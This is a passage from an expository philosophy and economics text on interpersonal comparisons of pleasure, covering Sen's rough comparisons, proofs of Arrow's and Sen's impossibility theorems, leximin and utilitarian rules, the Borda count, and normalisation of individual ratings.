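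The argument works better against large hidden differences than against small ones. It would be strange if two members of one species differed so much that Ben felt nothing, or a thousand times what Ann feels. But he could plausibly feel half as much again as she does, since people differ by such amounts in many bodily traits. Without evidence about who feels more, we have no reason to favour Ann or Ben, but also no reason to be confident that their units are exactly equal. Whether x or y has the larger total depends on a difference of only a third, which is too small to rule out by appealing to human similarity. Harsanyi himself accepted that some comparisons may not be possible. He thought an outsider may be unable to tell whether people who claim great enjoyment from an esoteric form of abstract art really feel it or are deceiving themselves.

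### What the evidence leaves open

List separates whether evidence settles comparisons from whether we can make them. A claim is underdetermined if it and some rival both fit all the evidence. It is indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact about which of them is right. He borrows the distinction from the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. Suppose speakers of an unfamiliar language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and both translations fit everything the speakers do if we suitably adjust how we translate other expressions. Translators can still choose between them by using conventions.

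List then considers what better evidence could establish. If we know only how each person ranks outcomes, or outcomes and gambles, every comparison between people remains open. He therefore supposes we also have some observable sign of feeling, such as facial expression or brain activity. Suppose a scanner gives the same reading when Ann hears her favourite song as when Ben hears his. If equal gains in pleasure produce equal readings in everybody, the two gains are equal. Each person's choices between gambles fix the size of their other gains relative to this one, which gives their scales a common unit. But the readings also fit the hypothesis that all Ben's pleasures are ten times as large, if each unit of pleasure moves the scanner only a tenth as far in Ben as in Ann.

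Comparing pleasures between people therefore depends on the assumption that feeling produces the observable sign in the same way in everyone. A realist thinks this assumption is true, perhaps because they think feelings are just physical states. A pragmatist adopts it because they think it is bad method to posit differences that nobody can observe. A sceptic sees no scientific reason to make any assumption on the matter. Sevilla's solution, which matches types of attitude to types of brain state, requires the assumption to be true, as the realist thinks it is. Researchers can check within one person that a brain state goes with a reported feeling, but they must assume that the same state carries the same amount of feeling in someone else.

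We could also do without scanners by stipulating that certain states count equally for everyone. We might decide, for example, that moving from severe deprivation to having plenty is an equal gain for each person. Together with people's choices between gambles, this fixes a common unit. Range normalisation is a stipulation of the same kind. List concludes that comparisons are possible even if evidence alone never determines them.

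This is enough to answer anyone who infers from the lack of evidence that comparisons are impossible, but it is less helpful to the hedonist, who wants to know whether x really contains more pleasure than y. If there is a fact about this, a ranking based on a convention may be wrong. If there is no fact, a different convention could reverse the ranking without anybody having made a mistake. Translators can accept this, because either translation of "Gavagai!" will help a visitor find the rabbit, but it matters more when giving Ann her concert leaves Ben worse off.

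### Extended preferences

Some theorists have tried to derive comparisons between people from extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. For example, someone might prefer being Ann at the concert to being Ben at home. A single person's ranking of such options already compares different people's lives. If everyone had the same ranking, as Harsanyi believed, it could serve as the measure of who is better off.

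The function V explains how people with Ann's psychology and people with Ben's respond to a concert, but it doesn't follow that Ann and Ben would agree about which of them it is better to be. Their agreement looks inevitable because V describes every life together with the psychology of the person living it. According to Broome, the argument that they must agree confuses the causes of preferences with their objects. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he concludes that if we could learn about well-being only from people's preferences, we could not compare it between people. He treats this as a reason to reject the premise. Sevilla objects that the method assumes perfectly sympathetic preferences. I can rank being Ben by pleasantness only if I already know how pleasant it is to be Ben, which was the original problem.

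If people's extended preferences differ, we need a way to combine them, and Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this is hard. They consider a rule on which one life is at least as good as another only if everyone ranks it at least as high. Under this rule, a single person who regards education as a curse would prevent an educated life from ranking above an otherwise equal uneducated one. In any sizeable country, almost every pair of lives would be incomparable. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and a theory that rules out nearly all such comparisons has failed.

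Other rules have the same defect if they meet a few conditions that resemble those of Arrow's theorem. One life must be better than another if everybody prefers it, and if a is better than b and b is better than c, a must be better than c. The independence condition requires the comparison of two lives to depend only on people's preferences between those two. The rule must treat everyone alike, though it may give Ann's preferences extra weight where Ann's own lives are concerned if it does the same for everyone else. And people's possible preferences must be varied enough. Greaves and Lederman prove that every person then has a veto, meaning that if even one person prefers a to b, the rule cannot rank b above a. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't require the rule to rank every pair, so it still holds if some lives are incomparable.

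Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence and suggest the Kemeny–Young rule as a starting point. This rule picks the ranking with the fewest conflicts with people's own rankings, counted pair by pair. Suppose three people rank three lives a, b, c from best to worst, and two people rank them b, c, a. The ranking a, b, c conflicts with each of the two on two pairs, making four conflicts. The ranking b, c, a would make six, and every other ranking makes at least five. The rule therefore puts a above b, although two people disagree. But it yields only an order, and calculating the sum requires knowing how much better off one person is than another. Greaves and Lederman know of no rule that supplies this. In a companion paper, *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2018), they reject the programme for other reasons. They argue that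 it must contradict the ordinary theory that well-being consists in satisfied preferences, yield too few comparisons, or take on other odd commitments.

Hedonists, by contrast, don't think that anyone's preferences make Ann's life more pleasant than Ben's. They think people who rank the two lives by pleasantness are estimating a fact, so those who disagree can't all be right. A rule for pooling these estimates need not give everyone equal influence, and someone who has lived among people like Ben may deserve more. But pooling the estimates makes sense only if there is reason to think that some of them are informative, and Robbins argued that none could be.

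### Comparisons that are possible but rough

Amartya Sen asked, rhetorically, whether the emperor Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains that Sen wanted a position between exact comparisons and none. As an invented example, suppose Nero gains 10 of his own points and 100,000 other Romans lose 5 of theirs each. The fire would raise total welfare only if one of Nero's points were worth more than 50,000 of anyone else's, a ratio more than 50 times Jevons's factor of a thousand.

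Sen's model replaces a single exchange rate between people's units with a set of admissible rates. One outcome ranks above another if it has the larger total at every rate in the set. If each has the larger total at some rates, the two are unranked. Let one of Ben's points be worth r of Ann's or Cal's. As before, x's total exceeds y's by 4 − 3r, so x is better only when r is below 4/3. If we know only that r lies between 1/2 and 2, x and y are unranked.

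Ann and Ben each rate another outcome, z, at 4, and Cal rates it at 6. Outcome x gives Ann 5 more points than z does, and Ben and Cal one fewer each, so x leads z by 4 − r.

| Value of r | Lead of x over y | Lead of x over z |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| 1 | +1 | +3 |
| 4/3 | 0 | +2.67 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 |

Outcome x ranks above z throughout the range, and would until r reached 4. The Pareto principle can't rank these two outcomes, because Ann prefers x while Ben and Cal prefer z. Rough comparisons therefore let us rank more pairs of outcomes than the Pareto principle does, but fewer than a welfare ordering would.

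Unranked outcomes aren't tied. If x and y were tied, any improvement to x would put it ahead. But if we raise Cal's rating of x by half a point, x's lead over y becomes 4.5 − 3r, which still ranges from +3 to −1.5, so the pair remains unranked.

The same reasoning works when everybody's unit is uncertain. Suppose that nobody's point is worth more than R times anyone else's. A change then certainly raises the total if the points gained are more than R times the points lost. Moving from z to x gains 5 points and loses 2, a ratio of 2.5, so it certainly raises the total if R is 2 but not if R is 3. Moving from y to x gains 5 and loses 4, a ratio of 1.25, so it is certain to raise the total only if R is below 1.25. When R is 1, this test is the same as comparing utilitarian sums. If R has no limit, only changes that benefit someone and harm nobody are certain to raise the total, which is the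 Pareto criterion.

This weakens Robbins's example of the caste. Even if we grant the man his tenfold capacity, a tax that takes one point from him and gives poorer people 12 points between them still raises the total. Pivato argues that many public decisions need only this kind of precision, including transfers from the very rich to the very poor, emergency medical care, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

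Pivato's own model starts from levels of welfare rather than units. He imagines Zara, who is healthy, comfortable and safe, and Juan, who is in a concentration camp or dying of haemorrhagic fever. Zara is better off on any account of welfare. If their circumstances were similar, we might be unable to say who was better off. The worst-off rule would have this difficulty in comparing x and y, because it has to decide whether Ann at 4 is better off than Ben at 3.

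Pivato defends such judgements by developing Edgeworth's point about comparing one's own pleasures at different times. Someone who says she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two quite different psychologies. A patient deciding whether to treat her depression has to compare the person she is with the person she would become. If people can do this, Pivato finds it plausible that they can also make some comparisons between themselves and others. A sceptic can reply that memory connects the pianist to her teenage self and that nothing similar connects Ann to Ben. Pivato's argument is more persuasive against the claim that comparisons between different psychologies make no sense than against the claim that we cannot know them.

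The middle position also needs a reason to believe that R has any limit. Jevons's argument works equally well for a factor of a million, so someone who accepts it in full will not condemn even Nero on grounds of total welfare. To set a limit we need some version of Harsanyi's assumption, but it is enough to assume that people's capacities for feeling are similar rather than the same. This assumption doesn't determine where the limit lies, and the ranking can depend on it, since x is better than y if r can be no higher than 5/4, but the two are unranked if r can be as high as 3/2. We can't tell which of these limits is right from what Sen and Pivato say about clear cases like Nero's.

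## What Arrow's and Sen's theorems rule out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no acceptable welfare rule can turn people's ratings into a sensible ranking of outcomes if the ratings show only order and we assume nothing about how one person's pleasures compare with another's. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this result still holds for cardinal ratings, which also show how large each person's gains are relative to that person's other gains.

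### Arrow's conditions

Arrow stated his conditions for rankings, and Sen restated them for welfare rules that take numbers as inputs. A profile is a full set of these numbers, one for each person in each outcome. With at least two people and at least three outcomes, the conditions are:

- Any profile: the rule produces a result for every possible profile.
- Ordering: the result ranks every pair of outcomes, possibly as tied, and is transitive, so that if x ranks no lower than y, and y no lower than z, x ranks no lower than z.
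- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in x than in y, x ranks above y.
- Independence: if everyone has the same numbers for x and y in two profiles, the rule ranks x and y the same way in both, whatever the numbers for other outcomes.
- No dictator: nobody is such that x ranks above y whenever that person is better off in x, whatever the other people's numbers.

A dictator in this sense doesn't need any power over the others. Ben would be one if the group's ranking put a concert above a film whenever he enjoyed the concert even slightly more, no matter how excruciating everyone else found it. Independence means that the group's ranking of the concert and the film can't depend on how anyone would feel about a walk.

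The utilitarian sum and the worst-off rule each meet all five conditions, so the conditions are consistent. They conflict with the further assumption that each person's ratings give only the order of outcomes for that person. Under this assumption, the overall ranking must stay the same when we apply a different increasing function to each person's ratings. Arrow's theorem is that no welfare rule meets both this requirement and the five conditions.

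Majority rule meets the requirement but can produce cycles. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) points out that this is especially likely when people are dividing something and each wants a larger share. Suppose there are three ways to share ten units of pleasure:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Ben and Cal prefer q to p, Ann and Cal prefer r to q, and Ann and Ben prefer p to r. Pleasure judgements can easily produce this kind of majority cycle, because each person reports only their own enjoyment. Sen concludes that voting procedures suit elections and committees but not judgements of welfare, since votes contain no direct comparison of one person's well-being with another's.

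### Why finer numbers do not help

Sen's theorem shows that no welfare rule meets Arrow's five conditions if each person has a separate cardinal scale. Ratings seem to contain more information than votes, since Ann's 9 for x and 4 for y look like a strong preference, but a rule can't take that strength into account without a way to compare Ann with Ben.

On a cardinal scale, we can multiply all of Ann's ratings by a positive number and add a constant without losing information. If we multiply by 19.8 and subtract 78.2, her ratings of 9 and 4 become 100 and 1. If we multiply by 0.02 and add 4.92, they become 5.1 and 5. Blackorby and Bossert show that we can turn any two unequal ratings u and v into any other two, u′ and v′, in the same order. The multiplier is a = (u′ − v′)/(u − v), which is positive because the order is the same, and the constant is b = u′ − au. If the two ratings are equal,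 adding a constant turns them into any other equal pair.

We can do this separately for each person:

| | Old ratings of x and y | Rewriting | New ratings of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 and 4 | 0.02u + 4.92 | 5.1 and 5 |
| Ben | 3 and 6 | (10/3)u − 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Cal | 5 and 6 | 8u − 39 | 1 and 9 |

Each rewriting preserves everything on that person's scale, so the rule must rank x and y the same way before and after. By independence, it must also rank them the same way in any other profile where people give x and y the new ratings, even if the ratings of every other outcome differ. The rule therefore gives the same ranking whether Ann has a great deal at stake or barely notices the difference. The ranking can depend only on the fact that Ann prefers x while Ben and Cal prefer y, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

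A cardinal scale adds information to an ordinal ranking only when there is a third outcome, such as one that Ann places two fifths of the way from y to x. But independence prevents the rule from using that outcome to rank x and y. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* quotes Sen's verdict that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". The argument doesn't apply to rules that drop independence, such as the Borda count.

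### The rest of the proof

Only the orders matter, so we can finish the proof using rankings. This version follows *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005). Let the outcomes be a concert, a film and a walk, and take any rule that meets all the requirements except, perhaps, the ban on dictators. We will show that this rule must have a dictator.

Suppose everyone ranks the walk either first or last. Then the group must also rank it first or last. To see why, suppose the group ranked the concert at least as high as the walk, and the walk at least as high as the film. Now suppose everyone who didn't already prefer the film to the concert comes to prefer it. Nobody has to change how they rank the walk against the other two, because it is at one end of each person's ranking. By independence, both of these group rankings stay the same, so by transitivity the group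 ranks the concert at least as high as the film. But everyone now prefers the film to the concert, so weak Pareto requires the group to rank the film higher, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies with the concert and the film swapped, so the walk can't be in the middle or tied with either of them.

Now let everyone put the walk last. By weak Pareto, the group does too. Ann then moves the walk from last to first in her ranking, followed by Ben and then Cal. Once all three have moved it, the group must put it first. Since the walk can never be in the middle, it must jump from last to first when one particular person moves it. Suppose that person is Ben, and compare the profiles on either side of his move with a test profile:

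| | Just before Ben's move | Just after Ben's move | Test profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | walk first | walk first | walk first, the others in either order |
| Ben | walk last | walk first | concert, walk, film |
| Cal | walk last | walk last | walk last, the others in either order |
| Group | walk last | walk first | concert, walk, film |

In the test profile, everyone ranks the concert against the walk as they did just before Ben's move, so the group puts the concert above the walk. Everyone ranks the walk against the film as they did just after Ben's move, so the group puts the walk above the film. By transitivity, the group puts the concert above the film, however Ann and Cal rank those two. Independence extends this to every profile in which Ben prefers the concert to the film, wherever people place the walk. The same argument with the concert and the film swapped shows that the group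 puts the film above the concert whenever Ben does.

Ben must also decide the pairs that include the walk. Repeating the argument with the film as the outcome that moves shows that somebody decides between the concert and the walk. That person must be Ben, because his move reversed the group's ranking of this pair while Ann's and Cal's rankings stayed fixed. Repeating the argument with the concert shows that he also decides between the film and the walk, so he is a dictator. The same proof works for any finite number of people and for more than three outcomes.

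The result depends heavily on transitivity. Independence stops the rule from using anyone's feelings about the walk to choose between the concert and the film. But if the group ranks the concert above the walk and the walk above the film, transitivity requires it to rank the concert above the film.

### Comparing levels

Arrow excluded comparisons between people because he thought they were meaningless. Allowing comparisons of levels, such as whether Ann at 4 is better off than Ben at 3, makes acceptable rules possible. One is the worst-off rule, but it can miss an improvement. If Ann's 9 for x rises to 10 and nobody else's rating changes, the lowest rating is still Ben's 3, so the rule ranks the two outcomes equally.

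Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, compares the worst-off people in two outcomes and, if they are equally well off, compares the second-worst-off, and so on. With ratings of 4, 5 and 9 in one outcome and 4, 6 and 6 in another, the worst-off people tie, and the second outcome ranks higher because its second-worst-off person has a 6 rather than a 5. Leximin meets the strong Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses, but it is not continuous. It ranks ratings of 4 and 10 above ratings of 4 and 5, but lowering the 4 in the first pair by any amount reverses the ranking.

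A rule that compares only levels can't take account of the sizes of gains and losses. Suppose a change raises Ben from 3 to 4, lowers Ann from 9 to 8 and affects nobody else. An increasing function applied to everyone's numbers can turn 3, 4, 8 and 9 into 3, 3.01, 8 and 100. This makes Ben's gain tiny and Ann's loss enormous, but the order of all the levels is the same, so the rule must rank the two outcomes as before. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that in conflicts of this kind the rule must favour either always the worse-off person or always the better-off person. Their proof assumes independence, strong Pareto, anonymity (it doesn't matter who has which numbers) and separability (people who are indifferent among all the outcomes have no influence). If we also exclude the mirror image of leximin, which favours the best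 off in the same way, only leximin remains.

### Comparing units

If we can compare different people's gains, we can use the utilitarian sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that it is the only rule that meets independence, strong Pareto and anonymity when people's numbers share a unit but not a starting point. Here too, the rule must produce an ordering for every profile.

We can illustrate the proof with Ann, Ben and Cal, who rate x at 9, 3 and 5, a total of 17, and y at 4, 6 and 6, a total of 16. Let y′ be y with Cal's rating raised to 7, so it also totals 17. We first show that x and y′ tie. Anonymity, together with the other conditions, lets us rearrange the numbers within an outcome. Because nobody's scale has a fixed starting point, we may also subtract the same amount from one person's numbers in both outcomes.

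| Step | x | y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ratings in increasing order | 3, 5, 9 | 4, 6, 7 |
| Subtract 3, 5 and 7 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Reorder | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Reorder | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The two lists are now identical, so x and y′ must tie. Cal is better off in y′ than in y and nobody is worse off, so y′ ranks above y by strong Pareto. By transitivity, x ranks above y too. The same steps reduce any two outcomes with equal totals to identical lists.

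Unlike Ng's argument from noticeable steps, this theorem assumes a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues for this assumption from a definition of comparability, then uses it to prove an Arrow-style theorem.

The theorem is a weaker argument for utilitarianism than it may appear. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the sum's indifference to inequality is built into the assumption about information. If we can't compare levels, we can't tell who is worse off, so we can't give that person priority. Someone who thinks we can compare levels as well as units has no reason to accept the assumption.

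Even so, allowing both comparisons leaves few possible rules under conditions close to those already used. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers studied rules for three or more people that meet independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. The last condition prevents the better-off person from winning every conflict. They proved that any such rule either is leximin or agrees with the sum whenever the totals differ. If the rule must also be continuous, only the sum remains.

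### Comparing with a shared zero

A shared neutral point allows a third escape, which is to rank outcomes by how few people fall below that point and let one person's ranking break ties. This rule satisfies weak Pareto because, if everyone is better off in x than in y, x can't have more people below the neutral point, and if the numbers are equal, the tie-breaker prefers x.

List's *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001) describes the possibilities that a shared zero opens as limited. One reason is that if everybody enjoys every outcome, nobody is below zero, so every comparison is a tie and the tie-breaker lets one person's pleasure settle the whole ranking. We can't avoid this with another rule that uses only order and the neutral point. The neutral point doesn't distinguish between outcomes that everyone enjoys, so only the order remains and Arrow's theorem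 applies again.

A shared zero is more useful if each person's numbers also show how many times more pleasant one outcome is than another. We may then multiply Ben's numbers by a positive amount but not add a constant, so we can no longer turn 9 and 4 into 100 and 1. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* emphasises that Sen's argument needs both of these changes. As long as all the numbers are positive, multiplying everyone's welfare together meets all of Arrow's conditions. So the product rule that Narens and Skyrms defend can work without a common unit, but it fails when some people are in pain.

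The table summarises what each kind of information allows.

| What the ratings carry | Rules that meet Arrow's conditions | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Order, or a separate cardinal scale for each person | none | |
| Order and a shared zero | head-count | one person breaks ties |
| Levels | worst-off rule, leximin | can't weigh gains against losses |
| Units | utilitarian sum, weighted sums | can't identify the worse off |
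| Levels and units | the sum, worst-off rule, leximin | can't detect shared hardship |
| Levels, units and a shared zero | also sums with extra weight for low welfare or for suffering | needs a neutral point that is the same for all |
| Separate multipliers and a shared zero | product | needs everyone above zero |

In *Essays in Welfare Economics*, Raschka (2024) combines strong Pareto with a single equity condition for conflicts between two people. Together, these conditions lead to majority rule, leximin or the utilitarian sum, depending on which welfare comparisons are possible. People who defend different rules may therefore agree about fairness and disagree only about what we can compare.

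### What a common scale leaves out

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that a rule based only on ratings with comparable levels and units cannot respond to some things that many people care about, although economists tend to regard such ratings as rich information. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's ratings changes no comparison of levels or gains, so a rule that uses only those comparisons must rank outcomes the same way whether everyone is thriving or wretched.

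Adding the square roots of the ratings makes an extra point count for more when a person's rating is low. Under this rule, x scores about 6.97 and y about 6.90 with the original ratings. If we subtract 2 from every rating, x scores 5.38 and y 5.41, so the ranking reverses. The rule therefore requires a true zero as well as comparable levels and units.

Inequality raises a similar problem. In one of Roberts's examples, a society of two people judges welfare levels of 10 and 10 to be exactly as good as 8 and 14. Halving every number and adding 5 leaves 10 and 10 unchanged but turns 8 and 14 into 9 and 12. Doubling every number and subtracting 10 turns them into 6 and 18. The society must judge both new pairs exactly as good as 10 and 10 too, so it can't accept slight inequality for the sake of a larger total and become stricter as the gap widens.

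Part of this restriction comes from using numbers without a fixed scale, the problem Morreau and Weymark illustrated with their example of halved welfare. The philosopher Jacob Nebel avoids this problem by replacing the numbers with the properties they represent, but we would still need to find out how well off people are.

Roberts also questions whether comparing gains and losses is enough to rank outcomes by total welfare. If we move from y to x, Ann gains 5 points, Ben loses 3 and Cal loses 1. If we know only that Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss, and Ben's loss is larger than Cal's, we can't tell whether her gain is larger than both losses together. The order would be the same if Ann gained 5, Ben lost 4.9 and Cal lost 4.8, but then the losses together would be larger. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of the gains and losses between the two outcomes it is ranking,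 it must add up the welfare of just two people, with equal weight, and ignore everyone else. With two people, it's enough to know whether one person's gain is larger than the other's loss.

A further outcome can supply what is missing. Suppose Ben prefers an outcome v to y by exactly as much as Cal prefers y to x. Then Ben's gain from moving from x to v equals his own loss plus Cal's, which is 4 points, and we only need to compare Ann's 5 points with that gain. Utility numbers already contain comparisons of this kind, which is how the sum can meet the usual independence condition. According to Roberts, few people realise that the standard theorems rely on "irrelevant" outcomes in this way.

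### What follows for pleasure ratings

Collecting more precise ratings does not get around Sen's theorem. A researcher could replace a scale of 0 to 10 with a slider from 0 to 1,000, and even establish that every step on Ann's slider marks an equal amount of her pleasure. But if nothing connects her slider to Ben's, a rule that respects independence can still use only the order in which each person ranks the outcomes. Labelling the top of both sliders "the most pleasant experience I can imagine" does not connect them by itself, because the top then depends on what each person can imagine.

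Adding up the ratings is compatible with the theorems, but they show that anyone who does so is assuming that one point is the same amount of pleasure for everyone, whether or not they defend that assumption.

The neutral point matters more for pleasure than for many other measures of welfare, because people often want to give suffering extra weight. Blackorby and Bossert describe rules that do this, which need a shared zero as well as comparable levels and units. Suppose each point below neutral counts 1.75 times as much as a point above. If neutral is at 5, x scores 0.5 and y scores 0.25, so x ranks higher. If neutral is at 6, x scores −4 and y scores −3.5, so y ranks higher. The plain sum ranks x higher in both cases, because moving the neutral point changes both totals equally.

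One objection to the theorems is that they require a rule to handle every possible profile, whereas a researcher has only the ratings people actually gave. For this reason, Raschka avoids conditions that connect different profiles. But he still finds that, under a weak assumption that some welfare comparisons are impossible, no ordering meets his two conditions. Roberts notes that theorists also don't need imaginary profiles if the actual outcomes are varied enough. A rule could instead leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, as Sen's rough comparisons do.

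The theorems also don't distinguish between a meaningless comparison and an unknown one. Roberts suggests that if there is a fact about how Ben's points compare with Ann's, we can estimate it and rank outcomes by their expected totals. In the earlier example, x led y by 4 − 3r, where r was the value of one of Ben's points in Ann's or Cal's points. If r is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2, the average lead is 0.25, so x ranks higher.

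The result of this method can depend on whose points we use. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1/2 or 3. Measured in Ann's points, x's lead is 2.5 in one case and −5 in the other, an average of −1.25, so y is better. Measured in Ben's points, the same leads are 5 and about −1.67, an average of about 1.67, so x is better. The results differ because the first calculation holds the size of Ann's points fixed across the two possibilities and the second holds Ben's fixed. To choose between them, we would need to know whether the uncertainty is about how much Ann feels or how much Ben does, and we can't learn that from their ratings.

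## The view that outcomes can be ranked without comparing pleasures

A group can rank outcomes without deciding how large Ben's points are relative to Ann's if it uses other information. The Borda count uses each outcome's place in each person's ranking, normalisation uses where the outcome's rating falls among that person's own ratings, and John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem uses preferences between gambles. Arrow's and Sen's theorems don't apply to the Borda count and normalisation because both methods drop the independence condition, so the ranking of x and y may depend on how people feel about other outcomes.

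### The Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French scholar, defended a voting rule that gives an outcome one point for each outcome a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points from all voters. Because the rule orders outcomes by their totals, it can't produce cycles. It also makes no assumption about how one person's pleasures compare with another's, since it uses only each person's ranking, which stays the same if their ratings are stretched or squeezed.

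The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the rule breaks independence with an example of 15 voters and four outcomes:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, before | y | x | z | w |
| Voter 1, after | x | y | w | z |
| Voters 2 to 7 | x | z | w | y |
| Voters 8 to 15 | z | x | y | w |

In the encyclopedia's version, each outcome earns one point more than the number of outcomes ranked below it, so first place earns 4 points and last place 1. The extra point doesn't affect the order. Before voter 1's change of mind, z has 52 points, x has 51, y has 26 and w has 21. Voter 1 then moves y and w between x and z, but still prefers x to z, and nobody else's ranking changes. Afterwards x has 52 points, z has 51, y has 25 and w has 22, so x overtakes z.

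A defender can say that the rule should work this way, because someone who ranks two outcomes between x and z probably cares more about the difference between x and z than someone who ranks none there, and a plain majority vote ignores this. This defence is reasonable if the listed outcomes are spread fairly evenly across everyone's feelings, but whoever draws up the list can choose outcomes that are spread unevenly.

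Suppose Ann prefers a concert to a film, and Ben and Cal prefer the film. Under the Borda count, which gives an outcome one point each time someone ranks another outcome below it, the film wins by 2 to 1. If we add the same concert from a slightly worse seat, which everyone ranks just below the original concert, the original concert and the film tie at 4 points each. If we add a seat that is slightly worse again, the original concert wins by 7 to 6, although we have learned nothing about how much Ann enjoys music. This sensitivity to which outcomes are listed also matters for reward models, because fitting one score to many people's pairwise comparisons can reproduce the Borda count.

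Borda's rule also rewards misreporting. If voter 1's true ranking is the one in the first row, z wins when voter 1 reports it. Voter 1 prefers x to z, and can make x win by reporting the ranking in the second row instead. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, every rule that accepts all rankings and always picks a single winner either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a false report.

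### Normalising each person's ratings

Normalisation keeps more of the information in the ratings. Range normalisation, also known as the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1, and places the others in proportion:

sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

The rule that adds up these scores is called relative utilitarianism. Variance normalisation instead gives everyone's ratings the same spread. It measures how far each rating lies from the person's average and divides by the standard deviation σᵢ, the square root of the average squared distance from that average:

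zᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − meanᵢ) / σᵢ.

If we multiply all of Ben's ratings by ten and add seven, neither of his normalised scores changes. Both methods therefore work when each person has a separate cardinal scale. However, they can disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben rate four new outcomes from 0 to 100:

| | a | b | c | d | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 42.6 |
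| Ben | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Total after range normalisation | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 | | |

Range normalisation ranks b above a, by 1.05 to 1.00. If we move from b to a, Ann gains 95 points and Ben loses 100, so with equal ranges his loss is larger than her gain. But three of Ann's four ratings are close together, which makes her standard deviation smaller than Ben's. Measured in standard deviations, she gains 2.23 and he loses 2.00, so variance normalisation ranks a above b.

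Range normalisation is attractive because nobody can dominate the group by having, or claiming to have, enormous feelings. Amartya Sen doubted that this made the zero-one rule especially fair, because other rules are just as symmetrical. For example, we could instead give each person's worst outcome 0 and scale the rest so that they sum to 1. In the example, this puts a ahead of b, by 0.95 to 0.55.

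In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord agree that the zero-one rule is not the best choice, but they also reject Sen's alternative. They work mainly on the parallel problem of how someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories against each other, but they offer their methods for both problems. Sen's alternative treats mirror-image ratings differently. Suppose Ann rates one outcome 100 and three others 0, while Ben rates one outcome 0 and three others 100. Ann's ratings sum to 100 and Ben's to 300. Equalising these sums would make a gap of 100 points count three times as much for Ann as for Ben, and it is hard to see why a rare pleasure should count for more than a rare misery.

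They object that range normalisation uses only the extremes of each person's ratings. Suppose Ann rates half of 100 outcomes 0 and half 100, while Ben rates one 0, one 100, and the other 98 either 49 or 51. In most choices where they disagree, Ann has her full range at stake and Ben has a fiftieth of his, so the ranking follows Ann's ratings. Variance normalisation reduces the ratio of their stakes from 50 to about 7, because Ben's standard deviation is only about 7 points and Ann's is 50.

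Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the ideal behind this "equal say" and try to make it exact. They treat a person's ratings of n outcomes as a point in n-dimensional space. People who rate every outcome the same have no influence on the ranking, and their points all lie on one line. The further someone's point is from that line, the more say they have. If we use straight-line distance, the distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's ratings, so equal say means equal variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest gap on any single outcome, equal say means equal range.

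They also consider what a little extra weight would do for each person if we knew nothing about how weight was divided among the others. Variance normalisation is the only method that gives everyone the same expected benefit from this extra weight, measured on the normalised scale itself. If we count how often the extra weight changes the decision rather than how much the change matters, the argument supports equalising the average gap between pairs of outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance normalisation is best because it is the only method both arguments support. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by someone who worked with them on the problem, however, says that in a sense the work failed, because no method was clearly best. It adds that no normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator is immune to lying. In the example, Ann can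 turn b's lead under range normalisation into a tie by lowering her rating of b from 5 to 0.

Equal say is a more natural ideal for votes than for pleasures. If Ben's ratings are accurate, he hardly minds which of the 98 ordinary outcomes he gets, while Ann minds a great deal, and a hedonist would not think it unfair if she got her way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several possible purposes for a normalisation. It could be a claim about how people's utilities really compare, which for pleasure would need evidence that everyone has the same range or spread of feeling. It could be a way to limit the influence of people with very strong preferences, even if those preferences really are stronger. Or it could be a fair way to reach agreement if there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. Only the last purpose fits the view that pleasures can't be compared, and on that reading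 the totals don't measure anything that anyone feels.

Daniel Hausman argued in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995) that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's utilities if utility merely represents the strength of their preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that variance normalisation is a counterexample. Even if Hausman were right, this would be more an objection to measuring welfare by preferences than a reason to adopt the rule, because, as Sevilla pointed out, a depressed person can count as no worse off than a happy one under it.

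### Which outcomes to include

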